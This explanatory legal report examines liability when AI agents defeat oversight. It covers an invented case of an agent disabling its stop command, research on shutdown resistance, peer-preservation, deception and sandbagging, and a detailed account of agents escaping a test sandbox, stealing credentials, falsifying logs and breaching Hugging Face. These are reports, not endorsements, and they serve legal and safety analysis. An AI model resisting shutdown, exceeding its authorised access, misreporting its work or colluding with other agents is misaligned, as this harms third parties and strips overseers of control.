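# Legal responsibility when an AI system itself undermines oversight or shutdown

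## What it means for an AI system to undermine oversight, and which laws could apply

An AI system undermines oversight when it defeats human monitoring, correction, containment or shutdown. Legal responsibility concerns who must then pay compensation, stand trial or answer to a regulator. Most liability rules and criminal prohibitions assume a human wrongdoer or a company whose people did something wrong. They are harder to apply when a system resists its operators and no person meant it to. *AI liability enters the real world* (2026), by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, describes a prominent example from July 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI got out of a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction.

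A smaller, hypothetical case is easier to analyze. A freight company licenses a model from the firm that trained it and instructs it to merge duplicates in old delivery records and delete what is left over. The records sit on rented storage that a veterinary clinic also uses. An employee notices the system working in folders it should not touch and sends the stop command. The system changes a setting so that the command no longer works, then finishes the job, overwriting four months of the clinic's patient files. The clinic has never dealt with the freight company or the firm that trained the model, and nobody at either company intended any of this.

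### The terms

The firm that trained the model is its developer, and the freight company that put it to use is the deployer. One company can be both. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of the systems built on them, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Real supply chains can be longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven stages from collecting training data to monitoring the system in use. A different company, perhaps in a different country, may handle each stage.

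The system in the case is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with little human input. Oversight covers the ways people watch, correct, confine and switch off such a system. The agent disabled the stop command, which is a form of shutdown resistance, meaning any action by a model that prevents or delays its shutdown.

Scheming is narrower, because it requires a model to pursue an aim that its developer or user did not set and to hide this from them. On the facts given, the freight company's agent did not scheme, because the company had set the aim of tidy records and the agent concealed nothing. A system can resist shutdown without having an aim of its own. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simulation, run by the developer Anthropic, in which an agent with an assigned business goal found emails about a plan to shut it down. The agent reasoned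 that it could not advance the goal while offline, and threatened to disclose personal information unless the company dropped the plan.

Loss of control is the loosest of these terms. In its plain sense, it means that those responsible for a system can no longer direct, contain or stop it, as was true of the freight company from the moment the stop command failed until the job ran out. Official definitions differ, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no common one among those in use. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The invented freight case falls well short of that. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models refers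 to risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. A United States bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is the broadest. Its list of qualifying behaviour includes subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms", which is close to what the freight company's agent did. The *Playbook* would probably class the case as a "deviation", its term for events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain.

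*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the safety report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system circumvents or opposes oversight, as happened at the freight company. Passive loss of control is slower and occurs when people hand over decisions until these become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise.

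### Ignoring, disabling and deceiving

The clinic could have lost the same files in other ways. The agent could have received the stop command and carried on, leaving the command intact. Or it could have falsely replied that it had stopped, after which the employee went to lunch. The clinic's loss would be the same in each case, but the differences may matter a good deal in law.

An agent that ignores an instruction looks most like a malfunctioning machine, and the dispute is likely to be about how well it was designed and supervised, and why nobody stopped it another way. An agent that disables a safeguard has also altered a computer system, which raises the question of why it could reach that setting at all. If the safeguard belongs to another company, the alteration may also be a wrong against that company. If the agent falsely reports that it has stopped, an employee who reads the report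 has less reason to cut off its access. The false report can therefore help a company that denies knowing of the danger, but it can also give the clinic a stronger complaint about the model itself. It may also corrupt the record that a court would later need.

Researchers who measure these behaviours make a similar distinction. The taxonomy in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) groups deception, persuasion and sandbagging (deliberately hiding ability) together because they manipulate what monitors observe. It uses "sabotage" only for direct interference with control mechanisms.

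At least one statute also distinguishes loss of control over a model from a model's deception of its developer. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, creates a class of reportable events called critical safety incidents, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring can count even if no one is injured, as long as it happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The enacted text also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

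### Civil, criminal and regulatory responsibility

In a civil case, the clinic itself sues. It usually seeks damages (money for its loss) and may also seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). It normally has to prove that its account is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

In a criminal case, a prosecutor brings the charge on behalf of the state and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction carries punishment. Companies can commit crimes, though they can't go to prison.

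Regulatory responsibility rests on duties that a legislature or agency has set in advance, such as a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident. A regulator can often enforce these duties with fines or orders before anyone has suffered a loss. The categories overlap in practice (an American state attorney general may bring a civil suit on the public's behalf), and one event can lead to liability under all of them, but their effects differ. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) treats both regulatory fines and civil damages as ways of making companies bear the cost of AI harms, but a fine ordinarily goes to the government and would not compensate the clinic.

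### What a claimant or prosecutor has to prove

Each legal wrong has its own rules, but many require an act, a mental element or a breach of duty, causation, and harm.

The act must be that of a person or company, and it can be an omission. In the invented case, several acts could qualify besides the disabling of the stop command. The developer trained and released the model. The freight company connected it to shared storage and left the stop command where the agent could alter it. A claimant may do better to rely on one of these earlier choices than to try to attribute the agent's conduct to a person or company.

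The mental element is the knowledge, intent or recklessness that a rule requires of the wrongdoer. Perjury, the Law Commission's example, requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or did not believe it was true. The Commission notes that when an AI system is involved, the test is what the relevant person knew, and information the system stored or inferred does not count as that person's knowledge. Many civil claims require no such state of mind. Negligence (liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care) depends on a breach of duty, which even a well-meaning company can commit. Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault.

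Proving causation usually requires showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A defendant may respond that an intervening event broke the chain of causation. The freight company or the developer might well argue that the agent's interference with the stop command was such an event.

Some offences and most reporting duties do not require harm, but a claim for damages generally does. The kind of harm also matters, because lost files are not a bodily injury and courts may not treat them as damage to property either.

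The Law Commission applies these elements to the example of a household robot that has passed every check and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. In negligence, even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. It is enough that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child somehow, which weakens any argument by the makers that the injury was unforeseeable. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty, and the family may have no claim in negligence. The Commission does not regard that result as peculiar to AI, since plenty of harm gives rise to no liability, but it asks whether the result is acceptable given the purpose of liability.

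### The responsibility gap

The central difficulty is that the agent did the damage but has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The freight company and the developer can both be sued or fined, but neither chose to disable the stop command.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, trace the difficulty to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which treats whatever causes harm as either a tool that a person controls or a person who answers for themselves. An AI agent is too independent to be a tool and lacks the legal status of a person. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was too general to count as an instruction to infringe, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool, so everyone involved can use the system's autonomy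 to deflect responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine a system's observable features, including its safety design, as evidence of the human choices behind it, without making AI a legal person.

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the first philosophical statement of the problem, before any of these systems existed. It starts from the premise that a person is responsible only for what she can control. This premise holds for an ordinary machine because the manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, the owner is responsible if a candle burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

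Learning machines do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its own camera which ground is safe to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed. As such machines spread, he writes, society must either give them up, which is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

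Matthias relies heavily on machines that keep learning after delivery, but many current models keep the same internal settings from one job to the next, so this half of the argument may not apply to the freight company's agent. The other half, that nobody can read off from a neural network what it has learned, applies fully. A larger weakness, for legal purposes, is that Matthias deliberately does not distinguish moral from legal responsibility. Control may be a condition of fair blame, but strict liability exists to make people pay even when they lacked control. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a dangerous type of machine without proper warning.

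Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), argue that losing control does not remove responsibility. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist has no control over the car, but she is responsible because she knew of the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a person who deploys an autonomous system knowing the kinds of accident it may cause is also responsible. Their argument concerns moral responsibility, not legal liability, and they accept that there may be a responsibility gap where the consequences were truly unforeseeable.

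In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about harm that nobody caused deliberately, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It found that English law can largely handle such harm without a special regime for AI and saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence should not apply, according to a summary by SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Matthias argues that makers become less responsible as systems become more autonomous, but the Taskforce found that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Liability tends to move toward the maker because the user has less to do with the result.

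The Taskforce's statement carries weight but does not bind any court. It covers only private law, not criminal offences or regulatory duties. According to the statement, developers of general-purpose models will probably be less exposed to liability where the harm comes from a downstream use that they could not foresee or that somebody else failed to test. The freight company's developer would surely rely on that.

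The disagreement is therefore smaller than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. Both camps allow that someone may answer for an earlier decision to build, sell or deploy the system, and for both a great deal depends on what that person could have foreseen. How much depends on it varies with the branch of law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) draws up a list of questions for the everyday transactions of AI agents, beginning with which legal person the agent acts for and whether that person had authority to do the act. For the clinic's lost files the list would look more like this:

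| Legal mechanism | Who would usually invoke it | The question in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Anyone bringing a claim or charge | Is disabling the stop command, in law, the act of the freight company, of the developer, or of nobody? |
| Offences requiring knowledge or intent | A prosecutor | Did any person know that the agent would alter the clinic's files, or consciously run that risk? |
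| Negligence | The clinic | Did either company fail to take reasonable care, and did that failure cause the loss? |
| Product liability | The clinic | Was the model defective because it could disable its own stop command? |
| Strict liability | The clinic | Must a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution? |
| Public nuisance and unfair competition | Mostly public authorities | Did a company endanger the public, or do business unlawfully or unfairly? |
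| Reporting duties | A regulator | Did the developer have to report the event, to whom and how soon? |
| Duties to keep a system stoppable | A regulator or a court | Did anyone have to ensure that the stop command worked, and who can order the agent off now? |

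## What tests show about models that resist shutdown or deceive their overseers

Several of the legal questions about the freight company's agent depend on what its developer knew beforehand, and much of that knowledge comes from experiments. Researchers give a model a task, order it to stop partway through, and record what it does. Published failure rates range from zero to above 99%, partly because some experiments count ignoring the order as a failure, while others count only disabling the shutdown mechanism or deceiving the people in charge.

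### The Palisade experiment and its critics

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen leading models math problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

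Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. Resistance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should comply even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% once the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

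Palisade also found that models disabled the script more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions of the company that builds a product on a model. This was unexpected, because OpenAI trains its models to rank the system prompt above an individual user's messages, and Palisade could not say why it happened. The result is awkward for deployers, because the system prompt is where the freight company would naturally put a rule about stop commands.

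For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a Google DeepMind team rebuilt the experiment and read the models' written reasoning. The company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs, though the team counted even an attempt to save work as a failure. Warning the model in advance that it must obey a shutdown notice raised compliance to 84%. In every remaining run, the model's reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. Compliance rose to 100% when the team also told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. It stayed at 100% when the prompt added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

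Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. It calls this an accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. Palisade's own follow-up, however, found that stricter instructions often reduced resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than its own prompts, so both sets of results can be right. An operator who writes a sensible instruction may get full compliance or less, depending on phrasing that few people would think important.

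A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model that obeys a clear order may still reason that staying switched on helps with most goals, but give explicit instructions more weight. A team member replied that a model can protect its current task without any general tendency to preserve itself, and that this was enough to explain the results. The reply did not rule out the general tendency, and the experiment cannot really separate the two explanations.

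### Results for newer models

The models in those experiments are now old. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones in *ShutdownMod*, using a setting closer to ordinary work. They took recordings of AI agents doing software tasks, inserted a shutdown request at various points, and had each model respond as if it were partway through the job. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

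Without the signature check, the rates were mostly much higher. On the command-line tasks, the shares of requests that each model did not obey were:

| Model | With a signature check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

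In 77% of the failures without a signature check, on the coding and command-line tasks together, the agent ignored the request and kept working, without refusing. An agent has some reason to doubt an unsigned message, since an outsider might have planted it. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding false shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of 32 such requests and Fable 5 for only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also obeyed unsigned requests more readily, so its greater compliance came with a much greater risk of being halted by an outsider. Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure, because about 61% of failures in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

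*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called IMPRESS to test 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios where nobody asks for anything harmful and a safe solution is available. The agents took the risky action that each scenario was designed to detect in 15.8% of the scenarios about resisting shutdown or restrictions, compared with 20.9% of all scenarios. The highest rate, 26.0%, was in scenarios that tempted agents to take shortcuts. The 15.8% rate is not directly comparable with Palisade's far worse figures, because IMPRESS counts acts such as deceiving someone or leaking private data under threat of shutdown, which an agent can do without touching the shutdown mechanism.

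### Deception and the protection of other models

An AI agent that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown may still interfere with another's. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models ordinary jobs, such as grading another model or managing its files, that, if done faithfully, would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all eight sometimes did, including by giving false scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying the other model's files to another server.

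Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a friendly history. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when none was. Some models behaved properly only when they appeared to be observed, which fits the definition of scheming. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly argued for an appeals process and openly refused to do the job, which at least lets the operator know that the job isn't getting done.

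These results are harder to attribute to badly written prompts. Google DeepMind researchers had reported in March 2026 that models' covert efforts to save themselves almost disappeared once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, and that companies hardly ever use such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language. Song also said that the team did not know why the models behaved this way. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training to avoid harm, which the models then applied too broadly.

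Developers report some of their own findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI obtained these results largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so they show its capabilities more than its tendencies. In broader tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model that involves tools.

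In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". Anthropic had become less certain after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with a "low" rating for the next version.

### What each explanation would mean in court

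If the model misread an ambiguous instruction, the focus shifts to whoever wrote it. In the freight case that is the deployer, which perhaps said nothing about stop commands. The developer would argue that one clear sentence could have prevented the loss, and could cite the 100% compliance that Google DeepMind reported. The clinic could respond by citing the same write-up, in which Google DeepMind concedes that users and developers can hardly be sure their instructions cover every situation an agent may meet. A developer that knows this, and knows which wording worked in its tests, will find it harder to blame a customer if it never shared that information.

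A second explanation is that training rewards models for completing tasks, so they come to treat a shutdown as another obstacle. A court would probably see that as a flaw in the developer's design. The models' statements in Biyani and colleagues' tests give this explanation some support. When told that its budget was nearly spent and that it must stop, Kimi K3 responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In 22% of failures on the command-line tasks, the model said that the task took priority, but in 39% it described the request as suspicious. Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements do not establish a model's real motive.

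*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour. Researchers trained models on short exchanges in which a model explains why its continued operation matters. The trained models defended their continued operation in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, most strongly when the training examples gave the most explicit reasons. In the published example, the model argued its case but did not use sabotage or deception. The finding would still help a claimant who says that the tendency came from a developer's choices. The claimant could add that competing models did better on the same test. The developer would presumably reply that a more obedient model is easier for strangers to switch off, as the false requests showed.

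Self-preservation is the most alarming explanation, but it may change the legal position least, because a court would still ask what people at the company knew about the tendency. Researchers have long argued that capable systems would avoid shutdown because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Thorstad thinks this argument needs further assumptions, since a system may also have goals that conflict with its own survival. Thorstad also does not believe the Palisade results are much evidence about catastrophe. They come from one harmless task, and most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from a single model.

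A claim for damages requires proving much less than a prediction of catastrophe does. Thorstad expects even sceptics to accept that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones will too. If so, shutdown resistance is a known hazard whatever its cause, and a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The cause matters more in deciding what the developer should have done. Better instructions may fix the problem if the model misunderstood them, and new training may fix it if the model learned to resist during training. Where the cause is unknown, as Song says it is for models that protect one another, the obvious precaution is a stop command that the agent cannot reach.

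### What a test can prove about a later event

A published test can show that a developer had notice of a danger by a certain date. The evidence is stronger if the developer tested the same model itself. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use a model, and the evaluation can block the model. After an accident, the record of that evaluation would show what the company looked for and what result it considered acceptable. Tests of different safeguards, such as the signature check, can also help show that a precaution was available.

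A test cannot show why an agent acted as it did in a particular incident. Fable 5's failure rate on the same tasks was zero in one setup and 23% in another, so a court would need to know how closely the test resembled the incident. A failure rate also does not establish what happened in any one run. Even if the clinic proved that the agent's model disables stop commands in 90% of trials, it would still have to prove that the agent disabled the command in this case.

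Good results deserve more suspicion than bad ones, because models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) complains that the card barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI admits to a related problem with GPT-6 Astra. Transformer quotes the company as saying that if the model secretly underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A developer that relies on a good result to show that it took care would have to explain why the result can be trusted.

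Questioning a model afterward does not reliably explain its behaviour either, because what it says can differ from what it does. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to judge whether a risky action was ethical, it endorsed the action in 3.25% of cases, but it took the risky course in 20% when it had to act in a full scenario. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap. The investigators measured how often several models continued an attack and also asked them whether the maintainer involved (someone who looks after a piece of software) was real. Three Claude models attacked even in circumstances where they answered that the maintainer was real, which weakens the excuse that those models took the situation for a simulation. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the investigators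 left it out of their main analysis.

Sometimes a test itself causes harm. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their cyber capabilities, which the company ran with reduced safeguards.

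## The Hugging Face attack and other escapes of 2026

The agents escaped from a test called ExploitGym. It gives an AI agent software with a specified weakness, and the agent passes if it exploits that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August 2026 that it runs such tests to learn how good a model is at hacking and what safeguards the model needs before release. The agents work in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate the system under test from the outside world.

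For this test, OpenAI turned off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions used in OpenAI's products or the second model that reviews risky actions there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on these tests either. The reason for turning off the filters does not apply to the monitors, because they only observe a model and do not block its actions.

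A second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with more safeguards.

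### Warning signs from May to July

The account of May and most of June comes only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators' remit began on 26 June and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later.

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required internet access it did not have. It tried and failed to break into an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on the same server asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and some were using leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.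 OpenAI has found no evidence that the agents' activity led to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic took the server down late on 4 July.

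On 5 July responders found signs of a break-in at administrator level. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and paused some tests. OpenAI then fixed the flaws it had found and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI states that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Other employees had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June, so a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the public summary published the same day. A claimant would quote the summary because it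 concedes slightly more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also takes the harsher view, reporting that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

### The attack

When testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

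On the evening of 8 July one of the stuck agents started what became the main new message board, and later posted a request for help. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They acknowledge that using one of the models involved was awkward.

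The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hugging Face inferred that the agents broke in to steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that most were mainly looking for information about the grader.

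On 9 July an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and the group used it as a base. On 10 July another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Early on 11 July agents got Hugging Face's systems to disclose internal credentials, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

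Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but they do not know why. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI stopped them because of the attack, which the company had not yet discovered. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Published figures for the length of the attack differ because they start at different points. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. That includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. Counting from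 then gives roughly the two and a half days that the California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Neither figure includes what the agents did afterwards inside OpenAI, where responders did not begin stopping the test until 19 July.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools that sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

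Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, where unusual activity set off a security alert the same day. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies established the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI made it public the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as Fatimah reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

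The complaint alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert came first, and the exchange with Hugging Face then revealed the connection. The report's version gives OpenAI's monitoring more credit, but in both versions the company learned of the attack about a week after it had ended. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim rests on the company's own retrospective tests, but it is a useful admission for anyone arguing that a workable precaution existed.

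### What the agents' reasoning showed

The agents' written reasoning strongly indicates that many of them recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", referring to Hugging Face. Another noted that the attack fell outside its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked a sample for agents that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, and found none.

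Such doubts seldom changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined altogether because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI quotes others that refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Some ruled out only certain actions. One kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

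A search of some 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, though a developer could have given them one. OpenAI now plans to train its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

Many agents also looked for ways to falsify their own logs, and some succeeded on a small scale, mostly to fool the automated grader. They wrote much less about hiding from people.

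It is uncertain how far any of this helps to prove a case against OpenAI. Under the Law Commission's approach, the agents' reasoning does not count as a person's knowledge, and no monitor was reading it at the time. The reasoning is better evidence of how the models behaved and of what a monitor would have caught.

### What OpenAI had told the agents

OpenAI instructed the agents to attack a named piece of test software through one specified weakness, and warned them that any other approach would fail. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face, so the company can argue that they disobeyed it. Its opponents can reply that OpenAI ordered highly capable agents to hack in a setting where the permitted method often could not work.

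The agents also took orders from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, writing that the user had not asked for this. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an approved tool and believes this training carried over to unapproved channels.

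Training had also worked against the instructions. One agent, asked to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into where the original was stored and copied it. Training rewarded the result, making similar conduct more likely. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The company says it found this pattern after the attack, so the pattern is better evidence of how OpenAI built the model than of what the company knew in early July.

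### Who was harmed

Hugging Face lost control of credentials, source code and some internal data. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. It found no tampering with the public models it hosts. However, agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, so part of the harm was disclosure.

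Several other parties could also bring claims, including the users whose leaked credentials the agents used, the Modal customer whose application they took over, and the holder of an account on a storage service that OpenAI does not name. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The losses are mostly intrusion, exposure and cleanup costs. Neither company has reported any physical injury, which affects what a claimant could recover and whether some laws required OpenAI to report the incident.

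### Other incidents

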